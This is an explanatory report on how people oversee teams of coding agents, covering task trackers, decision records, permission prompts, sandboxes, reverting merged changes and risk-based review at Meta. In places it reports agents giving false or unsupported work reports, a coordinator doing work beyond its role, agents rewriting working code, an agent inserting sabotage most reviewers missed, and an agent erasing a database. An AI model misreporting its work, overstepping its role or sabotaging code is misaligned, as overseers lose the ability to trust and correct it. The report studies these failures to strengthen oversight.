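Sarkar calls Beads, another tracker for coding agents, the closest alternative to grite. When two agents changed the same task at once in Sarkar's test, grite kept both agents' labels, while a simple tracker based on text files lost one agent's changes. Beads used to have similar problems because it kept tasks both in a local database and in a text file that Git copied between computers. According to *beads vs br* (2026), a comparison by Gas City, the company behind Beads, outdated copies overwrote newer data and deleted tasks reappeared. Beads now uses Dolt, a database with its own Git-like history, which merges changes field by field, so Sarkar's test is little guide to how the current version behaves.

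The main difference for someone investigating a problem is what the history contains. In Beads, leases stay on one computer and leave no history, so a reader can see which agent a task was assigned to, but not which agents tried to claim it and failed. However, Beads' *Architecture Overview* lists fields for design notes and for the reason a task was closed, and a special type of entry for decisions. This makes Beads better equipped to record reasons, if agents fill in the fields. Those reasons can later be lost, because Beads has a command that replaces old closed tasks with summaries and discards the original text.

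### What the grite evaluation measured

Sarkar tested grite with simple scripts instead of language models. The scripts picked tasks from a shared pool of abstract work units, so no code was involved. With 32 scripts, the results were:

| Condition | Completions that repeated finished work | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
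| Leases only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

A lease stops two agents from doing the same task at the same time, but it doesn't stop an agent from repeating the task later, so leases alone did little to reduce repeated work. In a separate run with more competition for tasks, there were 192 conflicting edits with leases, compared with 104 with no coordination. Sarkar doesn't explain this reversal.

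The test's design almost guarantees the 0%, because the scripts always skip a task that the record lists as finished. Language models may fail to check the record, and Sarkar acknowledges that the numbers will differ for real agents. The tests of the merge rules are more convincing because they concern the software itself. Across hundreds of randomly generated sets of events, copies that received the same events in different orders always ended up identical and lost no comments. Nobody has tested whether a person can use the log to explain a faulty change.

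### Squad's short-lived agents

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* described Squad, an open-source system that runs a team of agents on GitHub Copilot. Its makers had stopped trying to make each agent remember more. Agents now start fresh for every task, and anything worth keeping goes into text files in the repository:

1. A coordinator chooses a specialist agent and starts it.
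2. The specialist reads its charter (a description of its role and limits), notes from its earlier work, and `decisions.md`, the team's shared list of decisions.
3. It does the task and writes any new decision to a separate file in an inbox folder. Then its session ends.
4. An agent called the Scribe merges the inbox into `decisions.md`.

The inbox was introduced because agents had been writing directly to the shared files, and edits that each made sense alone combined into garbage without Git reporting a conflict.

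Because everything is in Git, a person can see who added a decision, when they added it and what it replaced. On a test website, the makers could trace new features, such as sorting and page numbers, to the commits that added them and to the complaints from other teams of agents that had prompted them.

Squad's makers also learned that agents don't reliably follow written rules. The coordinator, whose instructions had grown to more than 2,000 lines, sometimes did the work itself instead of starting a specialist. For important rules, Squad now uses hooks, pieces of code that run before or after an agent uses a tool. Hooks can block dangerous commands and writes outside a certain folder, and can stop an agent from revising its own work after a reviewer has rejected it. Enforcing these rules no longer depends on `decisions.md`, but people can still read there why the rules exist.

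This account comes from the makers themselves and includes few measurements. They admit that agents still stray from their roles and that shortening old records can remove the one reason a decision was safe. An agent then acts on incomplete information, which is hard to notice because the step looks sensible.

### The consensus-layer proposal

Squad records decisions after agents make them, whereas Wang, Hao and colleagues want people to settle important ones before agents write any code. In their example, agents are asked to make slow tools "asynchronous" without breaking existing assistants. One agent makes the tool return a job number the assistant can use to check progress. Another changes how the assistant calls the tool but still makes the assistant wait, and a third expects the tool to report back. Each change passes its own tests, but the combined system doesn't work because nobody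 decided what "asynchronous" meant.

The proposed "governable consensus layer" is a versioned record of the whole project. At version *t*, its state is

*S*ᵗ = (*I*ᵗ, *C*ᵗ, *A*ᵗ, *E*ᵗ)

where *I* is what people have asked for, *C* the project's commitments, *A* the code and other working files, and *E* the evidence, such as test results. A change goes through these steps:

1. People or agents list possible interpretations of a request, and an authorized person chooses one. The others stay in the record.
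2. An agent submits a proposal that names the version it started from, the commitments and code it would change, and the evidence it needs.
3. The system withholds approval if the proposal is outdated, conflicts with another or lacks evidence, unless an authorized person grants an exception.
4. A person approves or rejects the proposal, and the system records who decided and why.

Each test result applies to a particular version of the code, so an old pass doesn't count for new code. "Consensus" here means whatever authorized people have accepted, and agents don't vote. The process is meant only for changes with wider consequences, such as changes to shared interfaces or permissions. Other changes go through ordinary review.

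In the prototype, Consensus Control, one review concerned a quiz game that had to offer exactly three hints per question. The linked code added missing hints but left any extra ones in place, so a reviewer could see that the upper limit needed checking. The system had disabled approval because the tests hadn't run.

Linking commitments to code automatically is much harder. The system has to turn an intended change into code, independently work out from the code what changed, and compare that with the intended change. So far it can do this only when the change replaces one Python import with another. It compares the file, the old module and the new module, and all three matched in the reported test. A match doesn't prove that the code is right, because both steps could make the same mistake.

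### The 10-person study

In August 2026, ten experienced researchers and developers used Consensus Control for three days on their own projects. They said it helped them understand agents' pull requests more clearly and quickly. In a questionnaire that compared it with their usual work in Codex, all ten agreed that it helped them judge evidence, but only four agreed that they decided faster. None agreed that it took less mental effort.

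The same people also reviewed two written cases in three formats: excerpts from the sources, an organized ledger, and the ledger with an index of connections. They scored 18, 20 and 20 out of 20, respectively. Both misses came from one person, who marked the evidence as adequate because it was enough to reject the change. That person's reasoning was right, so the formats made no real difference.

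The cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference between the formats. All ten participants had already answered both cases correctly in a pilot, and they then saw each case again in every format. Both changes needed correction, so a reviewer who never approved anything would have avoided every unsafe approval. The study didn't measure how long participants took, and it compared only text formats, not the prototype's graphical interface. Wang, Hao and colleagues call the study preliminary and plan to test harder cases. In their final feedback, all ten participants asked for the code changes and for evidence from running the code, so they evidently didn't see a list of commitments as a substitute for either.

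### Tracing a missing contact to a decision

A much simpler record can already help a person undo a bad decision. Suppose the address book contains two people called Adam Reed, and a search finds only one of them. The project has this record:

```text
COMMITMENT 4 (since 12 May, replaces commitment 1)
find returns a dictionary with one contact per name.
Source: decision 9

DECISION 9 (12 May)
Request:     "Make invitations faster" (Maria)
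Chosen:      Dictionary with names as keys
Rejected:    List with an index of contact numbers (more code)
Assumption:  No two contacts share a name
Evidence:    Speed test at commit a41f
Approved by: Maria
Commits:     a41f (contacts.py), b07c (invite.py), c3d9 (labels.py)

EVENTS (12 May)
09:10  Agent 2 claims contacts.py
09:14  Agent 3 comments: "Some users have duplicate names"
09:20  Maria approves decision 9
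09:55  Agent 2 merges a41f
```

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Git shows that commit `a41f` last changed the faulty line, and the commit message mentions decision 9.
2. Decision 9 rests on the assumption that names are unique, which is false. The events show that an agent pointed this out six minutes before Maria approved the decision. They don't show whether she saw the comment.
3. Undoing `a41f` alone would break invitations and labels, whose code now expects a dictionary. The decision lists all three commits, so the developer undoes them together, newest first, with `git revert c3d9 b07c a41f`.
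4. The developer adds decision 10, which restores commitment 1 and requires a test with two identical names. Decision 9 stays in the record, marked as reversed, so that the next agent asked to speed up invitations doesn't repeat it.

Reversing a decision isn't always this easy. Later commits may rely on the dictionary, and undoing the code doesn't restore lost data. If the program has already saved the dictionary over the contact list, the second Adam's entry is lost unless there is a backup. The record also helps only because somebody wrote down the assumption that names are unique, which an agent that took it for granted might never have mentioned.

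### Whether one text file can serve agents and people

GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* argues that agents and people should read the same plain-text files, and says the decisions file provides "a perfect audit trail of every decision the team has made". Sharing files lets people read and correct exactly what agents will read, without special software. OpenAI's team keeps its agents' plans under version control for similar reasons. But the audit trail is not perfect, because the file contains only the decisions that agents write down, and the Scribe removes those it considers duplicates.

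Length is one problem. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that instruction files for agents keep growing because people rarely delete old instructions. Squad's decisions file can reach hundreds of entries, and Squad then moves old ones to an archive to save space in agents' context windows. This is reasonable, but agents and people then no longer rely on the same record. A person who finds a rule in the archive may wrongly assume that agents still follow it.

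Outdated entries are more dangerous. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested agents on 40 small projects built with instruction files that contradicted the existing code. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code reported the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex changed working code to fit the outdated instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those rewrites broke tests that had passed. When one added sentence gave existing code precedence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

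That sentence works well when the file is wrong, as it always was in this experiment, but it could do harm when the code is wrong. In the address book, an agent that trusted the code over commitment 1 would keep the change that loses contacts. It would be safer to apply the sentence only to descriptions of the code and let commitments a person has approved take precedence, or have the agent ask.

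People may never hear about outdated entries. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in projects with real outdated instructions. One instruction file listed a test command for a folder that had moved, and agents tried to use the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair ran no tests. The agents nearly always fixed the bug anyway, but they never corrected an outdated instruction. Each new session therefore runs into the same problem, and the person in charge sees only successful repairs.

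The reasons in a record may also be wrong from the start, because agents often write them after finishing the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one disputed report, an agent stated as fact that an audio component had caused a program's silence, although this was only one possible explanation. If such a claim ends up in a decision record, later agents may treat it as settled.

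A log of events makes these accounts easier to check. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the session. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. Such a detector can establish whether a test ran or the evidence supports a diagnosis, but it can't confirm an agent's motives.

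A single text file works well for a short list of current commitments, which both agents and people need to read in full. The event log should be kept elsewhere, because it is too long to read in full and must stay unedited to be useful as evidence. The reasons for a decision are most reliable if somebody records them when choosing between options, before an agent has written code that needs justifying. According to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), software architects in a focus group were happy to let AI write decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind the decisions.

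## What human oversight of several agents involves

Human oversight means people can know what agents are doing, judge it, and redirect, stop or undo it. It also requires someone who can answer for the result. A record of the reasons for a decision is useful only if someone has the time to read it and the authority to act on it. A coordination protocol can strengthen one part of oversight while weakening another, so it helps to define the parts separately.

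### Knowing, judging, intervening and answering

| Ability | What a person needs | Address book example |
|---|---|---|
| Know | Timely information about what each agent is changing or waiting for | Seeing that an agent is about to change what `find` returns |
| Judge | Enough understanding and evidence to tell good work from bad | Realizing that a dictionary would lose one of two people called Adam |
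| Intervene | A way to redirect, stop or undo the work that takes effect in time | Stopping the agent before others write code for the dictionary |
| Answer | Authority over the decision, and enough of the other abilities to explain it | Telling a user why a contact disappeared, and putting it right |

Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, suggest ways to measure two of these. They would measure judgment by how often a person's verdict on an agent's work is correct, and intervention by how closely the agent's behavior afterwards matches what the person wanted. By these standards, someone who reads every line but misses the errors is a poor judge, and a correction that the agent ignores gives the person no control.

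With several agents, people also need these abilities for the combined program. In the price cache example from Xia and colleagues, someone could read and approve both changes without realizing that a bulk update leaves the old price in place.

### Three hard cases

A person who approves every request without reading it has some power to intervene, because they could refuse at any time, but they don't know what they are allowing. Whether they could oversee the agents properly depends on their workload. If five requests arrive per day, they could review each one and are neglecting to do so. But if three agents each ask every two minutes, a request arrives every 40 seconds on average, and nobody could judge them all properly. An employer could still blame the person for a bad approval under that workload, but it would be unfair to hold them responsible.

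A second person who reads everything but can't stop a run is an observer, although being able to throw away the result afterwards gives them some control. That may be enough for an experimental browser like Cursor's, but not for a program that emails customers during the run.

The third person sets the rules and never looks at the code, like the woman in Ferris and Bonilla's case study. This can be real oversight, but only of what the person can see or test, which in her case didn't include the backups.

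A person therefore has oversight of some aspects of a project and not others, and only if they can act in time.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar list. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 comes closest to the ability to answer for the result, because it requires organizations that use such systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

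By this standard, the person who approves everything unread probably has automation bias, and the person who can't stop a run lacks a required power. The person who sets the rules could meet the standard if they understand the system's limits and can tell when it goes wrong.

The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. Writing software isn't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't apply to an ordinary coding agent. If agents write an AI system that ranks job applicants, employers must be able to oversee that system, but Article 14 doesn't cover how people supervised the agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes oversight as becoming "a strict legal mandate" for engineering organizations, a description that is too broad for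 most software.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring would apply from December 2027 at the latest.

### How developers supervise an agent

Three studies looked at how experienced developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others at around the same time. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work on their own projects, had them draw diagrams of how they supervise, then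 looked for the same patterns in 102 Reddit threads.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight: control in advance, joint planning with the agent, live monitoring and later review. Park and colleagues divide the work into seven stages, adapted from an older framework for supervising autopilots and industrial robots:

1. **Plan:** the developer sets the goal and limits, often with the agent's help.
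2. **Monitor:** the developer watches the agent work.
3. **Wait:** the developer does something else in the meantime.
4. **Review:** the developer checks the finished work.
5. **Teach:** if something is wrong, the developer tells the agent what to change, and the agent resumes work.
6. **Manual Fix:** alternatively, the developer corrects the code by hand and reviews it again.
7. **Update Assets:** the developer may add what they have learned to instruction files or other shared resources for the next task.

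All three studies found that developers put a lot of effort into planning, partly to save work later. They set limits in instruction files, banned certain actions and broke large tasks into pieces. Two of the developers Huang and colleagues observed had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. In the Reddit threads, some developers listed the files an agent could change and stated what it must not do.

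Live monitoring was much less common in the interviews. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to never actively followed an agent's reasoning, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they did notice a problem, redirecting the agent often didn't work. One developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a sample of 30 Reddit threads, where they marked 366 passages about review and only 73 about monitoring, although this measures what developers write about, not how they spend their time.

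Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, whose review practices varied more than the paper's title suggests. Nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code, but watched the agent's decisions and tested the program. Their reviews may have been less thorough, but they still exercised some control.

### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers use because they can't check everything:

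- They treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did.
- They treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the code and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

The researchers see these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but a shortcut is safe only if something else will reveal the errors it misses. Skimming is reasonable for a prototype that its developer will try out and throw away. It is riskier for code that deletes old accounts once a year, because a fault may go unnoticed until the accounts are gone.

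Tests are the most useful of these shortcuts, provided someone has checked them. Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues point out that if an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests aren't independent evidence. An agent that wrongly assumes names are unique will probably write tests in which no two contacts share a name.

Reading everything isn't always enough either. One developer in the interviews reviewed every line of a feature before releasing it, but it was written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, and they admitted they couldn't judge Go code well. Even experienced developers can miss deliberate faults. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Ordinary mistakes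 may be easier to find because nobody has tried to hide them, but reviewers usually get no warning about them.

### From one agent to several

A developer running several agents can supervise one while waiting for another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their own research organization who regularly work this way. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. They arranged windows across several screens, kept notes for each task and watched for small signs that an agent had stopped. Some still missed questions and found that an agent had been waiting for an answer while they worked on something else. One couldn't remember what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it.

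ParallelPilot is a web application that tries to reduce this work. It runs alongside a developer's usual tools and has three parts:

1. A planning screen uses GPT-5.6 Sol to find tasks that change the same file or need each other's results. It suggests which agent should do each task and in what order, and the developer can edit the plan. In the address book, it should put two tasks that change `contacts.py` one after the other.
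2. A logger saves each session as a full record, a medium-length summary and a brief status report.
3. A dashboard shows which tasks are done, running or next. It draws attention to agents that have finished, asked a question, run into an error or become stuck. The developer then answers in the agent's own window.

Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 people from their company. All had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each person worked on two small apps for up to 20 minutes each, one with ParallelPilot and the other with GitHub Copilot alone, in varying order. Each app had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that depended on each other.

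| Result | Source | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | Logs and recordings | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents used at once | Logs and recordings | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents people would feel comfortable supervising | Own estimate | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Understood how tasks depended on each other | Rating, 1–7 | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | Rating, 1–7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
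| Felt in control | Rating, 1–7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | Rating, 1–7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences aren't statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### What the ParallelPilot study measured

People clearly finished more work with ParallelPilot. They also used about one more agent at a time, though this may be partly because ParallelPilot's default plan uses three. The figure of four agents is a prediction by people who were mostly new to this kind of work, and the researchers didn't test how well anyone supervised four agents.

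The rating for understanding dependencies has a similar weakness, because ParallelPilot displayed the dependencies on the screen and no participant had to explain them without it. Still, six of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first seemed to learn something from it, which they applied when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared a file.

The study provides even less evidence on how well people judged the agents' work. Participants didn't have to review code or merge changes, and the study didn't measure how many errors they noticed. When asked which setup made it easier to verify the results, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

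A few participants felt that ParallelPilot weakened their grasp of the work. Without it, they had to work out what an agent was doing each time they returned to that agent, which was tiring but kept the details fresh in their minds. One described using the tool as "giving up my internal representation". ParallelPilot therefore seems to have made it easier to know when an agent needed attention, but not to decide what to do about it. Long and colleagues recommend giving people a quick way to get from a status report to the code and evidence behind it.

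### When agents supervise other agents

Some developers handle larger numbers of agents by having agents do part of the supervision. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied, developers used agents to detect when others were stuck and to review code before a person saw it. Some chose reviewing agents from different companies, hoping they wouldn't miss the same problems. One developer's program passes messages between Claude and Codex, and stops and alerts the developer if anything unusual happens.

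*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. Groth runs a small Mac software company alone. Each area of the business has an orchestrator that assigns work, follows up on it and brings back questions that need a decision. Another agent coordinates the orchestrators and sends a summary every morning. A fresh agent reviews each change before it is merged.

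One of the company's products, Sensei, had 662 pull requests merged in five days, or about 132 per day. If Groth spent eight hours a day reviewing only these, each would get less than four minutes, so Groth can't have examined most of them closely. In this system, Groth can oversee mainly the priorities and the questions that the orchestrators pass on.

This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it depends on the orchestrators recognizing what needs a decision. If an orchestrator reports nothing about `find`, there may be no problem, or it may have missed one. Checking a few randomly chosen changes that no agent had flagged would help distinguish these two cases. It would also give the person some direct contact with the code.

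### Permission prompts and sandboxes

A permission prompt lets a person stop an action before it happens. The harness pauses the agent, shows the proposed command or edit, and waits for the person to approve or reject it. Claude Code does this by default before it runs commands or changes files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also says that people get tired of the prompts and stop paying close attention.

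One alternative is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The agent can then work without asking for permission each time. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to set up each new capability. Sandboxes also can't prevent bad changes to shared code, since an agent with permission to edit `contacts.py` can break `find` without leaving its sandbox.

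People can also turn off all prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is a compromise in which a model decides whether an action is safe enough to run. Willison considers this better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

Permission prompts can also depend on what is at stake. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, since they could otherwise change their own permission settings. They must always ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

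Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond when an agent asks permission to act. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The researchers recommend making it clear whether an action can be reversed, and letting people distinguish between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. If someone only refuses to let an agent delete a file of contacts, the agent may try to empty it instead.

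### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Some of those actions may have been low-risk, so the figure probably overstates the danger. But careful code review can't make up for careless approval, since a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems were more likely to approve actions without close review, possibly because they use agents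 more and so encounter more problems and more approval prompts.

Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which an agent overstepped. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than individual approval or automated review did. Writing rules is therefore not an easy solution to prompt fatigue, at least for people who haven't had a chance to improve their rules after seeing them fail.

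Anthropic's own research, based on millions of interactions up to early 2026, found that people oversee Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

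These figures suggest that experienced users move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. But people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next prompt. The data also come mostly from short stretches of work, with a median of about 45 seconds per turn. A person can watch one agent for that long but not five agents for an hour each, so they would have to depend on alerts. Alerts work when an agent asks a question, but not when it makes a mistake without noticing.

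Developers want more than reliability from agents. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for clear limits, visible actions or reversible results.

### Pausing one agent in a team

Pausing a single agent is simple. The harness stops calling the model, and the files stay as they are until the person decides what to do.

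When a person pauses one agent in a team, the others carry on. If the paused agent holds a lock, they may have to wait for it. If it holds a lease, the lease may run out, and another agent could take over the task the person wanted to stop. A pause therefore has to apply to the task as well as the agent, so that no other agent can claim it.

Stopping every agent avoids this but wastes a lot of work, and it may leave the project half changed. If one agent has updated `find` and another is still updating the code that uses it, stopping them immediately leaves a program that doesn't run. It would be better to let agents finish or undo their current step, unless they are doing damage. The AI Act requires that a system halt in a safe state, which reflects the same concern.

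### Why merged changes are hard to undo

With one agent, undoing a change is often easy, and some of the developers in Huang and colleagues' study used version control for this purpose. The command `git revert` adds a new commit that reverses an earlier one. With several agents, it can cause a new fault, even if Git reports no conflict:

1. At 9:00, an agent merges a change that makes `find` return a dictionary.
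2. At 9:10, another agent starts on birthday reminders in its own worktree. It begins with the latest code, so it writes the reminders to use a dictionary.
3. At 9:30, a person notices that the dictionary loses contacts and reverts the change. `find` returns a list again.
4. At 10:00, the second agent merges the reminders. It never edited `find`, so Git keeps the reverted version and combines the two without complaint.
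5. The reminders crash because they receive a list instead of a dictionary.

When the person reverted the change, the reminders weren't yet in the main branch, so a search of the merged code wouldn't have found the problem. To undo the change safely, the person also has to know which running agents started from the faulty version. They can then pause those agents, revert the change, update the worktrees and have the agents revise and retest their code.

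The number of changes affected by a faulty one grows quickly. Suppose agents merge 20 changes per hour and 5% of them build directly on the faulty change. After 15 minutes, there is probably nothing else to repair. After eight hours, about eight merged changes depend on it, and others may depend on those eight. Finding the error early therefore matters much more than having a convenient undo command.

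If many changes depend on the faulty one, it may be easier to write a new change that repairs it. In the address book, the dictionary could store a list of contacts under each name, which would keep both Adams. This preserves the later work but limits the person's choice. They could have rejected the dictionary in the morning, but by evening keeping it may be the only practical option.

Some actions can't be undone. Reverting code in Git doesn't recall an email that the code has already sent to every contact. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an incident in which a Replit agent erased a database. People can pay attention to only so many permission prompts, so it makes sense to save the prompts for actions like these and rely more on tests and later review for changes that are easy to reverse.

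## Whether human approval must slow the agents

Bad changes get harder to undo as other work builds on them, so an obvious safeguard is to have a person approve every change before it enters the main branch. But this seems to give up the speed that makes agents useful. The argument that a project must choose between speed and control goes roughly as follows:

1. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them.
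2. If every change has to wait for a person, the project can advance only as fast as people read.
3. If changes don't have to wait, some will enter the project unread.
4. People who haven't read the changes don't control the software.
5. A project must therefore either slow its agents down or give up human control.

This argument works against a rule that people must read every change. It is much weaker against other kinds of approval, because people can choose which changes to read and can control some properties of a program without reading its code.

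### When a backlog grows

Suppose agents submit *a* changes per hour and reviewers can read *r*. If *a* is larger than *r*, the backlog after *t* hours is

(*a* − *r*) × *t*

Cursor's agents peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Reading each commit for one minute would occupy about 17 people at a time. Agents also run at night and on weekends, so keeping up with that rate all week would take about 70 people working 40 hours each. The project averaged fewer than 180 commits an hour, which three readers at a time could handle, but a minute is hardly enough to judge even a small change.

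Queues form even before reviewers reach their limit, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a change takes 1/(*r* − *a*) days on average from submission to the end of its review, where *r* is the number of changes reviewers can read per day and *a* is the average number that arrive per day. If reviewers can read 20 changes a day, the average is half a day when 18 arrive per day and a full day when 19 do.

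An agent can start on something else while its change waits for approval. The delay matters most when other work depends on the change, because agents must then either wait too or build on code that a reviewer may reject.

### Whether people keep up

Human reviewers at Meta are falling behind as agents write more code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of this growth. The average change also doubled in size, so each developer was responsible for roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

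The picture is less clear in open-source projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests, apparently the same ones that Xu and colleagues used to measure overlap. No review took place on 61% of them, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. But many of these repositories may review little of anything. In repositories that also had pull requests written by people, the difference was much smaller:

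| Who reviewed | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests in the first column and 31% in the second, counting those without a review. But about 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

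Later data show more human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for people's. In 40.1% of cases, though, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent, while the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's only if that developer's check counts as independent, and otherwise gets less.

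Studies also disagree about how much effort these reviews take. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that people go through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests get more comments but merge sooner, though the differences were negligible overall. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests get less discussion. These findings suggest that most open-source projects were not yet overwhelmed in early 2026, although agents' share of GitHub pull requests more than doubled between March and September. The findings don't show how carefully people read.

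Approval also isn't an empty formality. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study in which projects rejected 46% of the fixes that agents proposed.

### Review by risk at Meta

Meta's response was to stop having people review every change. Its system, RADAR, handles a change from an agent as follows:

1. Fixed rules send some changes straight to a person, for example those that affect code subject to financial reporting law.
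2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from sources with a good safety record can continue if they are among the safest 50%, and most others must be among the safest 20%.
3. A language model reads the code. It accepts the change only if it finds no sign of risk and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. An accepted change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

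A change that fails any of these steps goes to a human reviewer. The default is stricter for changes that people write, and only the safest 5% of those can merge before human review. A person reviews them after they merge, unless they also pass a stricter set of checks.

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000, handling up to 25,000 a day. Meta reverted these changes a third as often as others, and they caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. This mostly shows that RADAR is good at picking safe changes. To find out what human review would have added, Meta would have to compare low-risk changes that had it with similar ones that didn't. The only hint is a footnote that seems to mean experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

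RADAR's effect on speed is also unclear. Adams and colleagues report that it cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long to close.

### A day with 100 changes

Suppose agents submit 100 changes a day, the risk model flags 10 of them as high-risk, and people have time to review 20. If every change has to wait for approval, 80 are left unreviewed after the first day. After five days the backlog is 400 changes, which would take 20 days to review.

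Alternatively, people could read the 10 flagged changes and 10 chosen at random from the other 90. How well this works depends on how many faults the model misses. Adams and colleagues give the example of a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. At that rate, if 5 of the day's changes are faulty, 3 would be flagged and 2 would not. Assume also that reviewers notice 80% of the faults in the changes they read, which is probably optimistic.

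| Policy | Changes decided that day | Faulty changes caught | Faulty changes let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change waits | 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Read 20 at random, merge the rest | 100 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Read 10 flagged and 10 at random, merge the rest | 100 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

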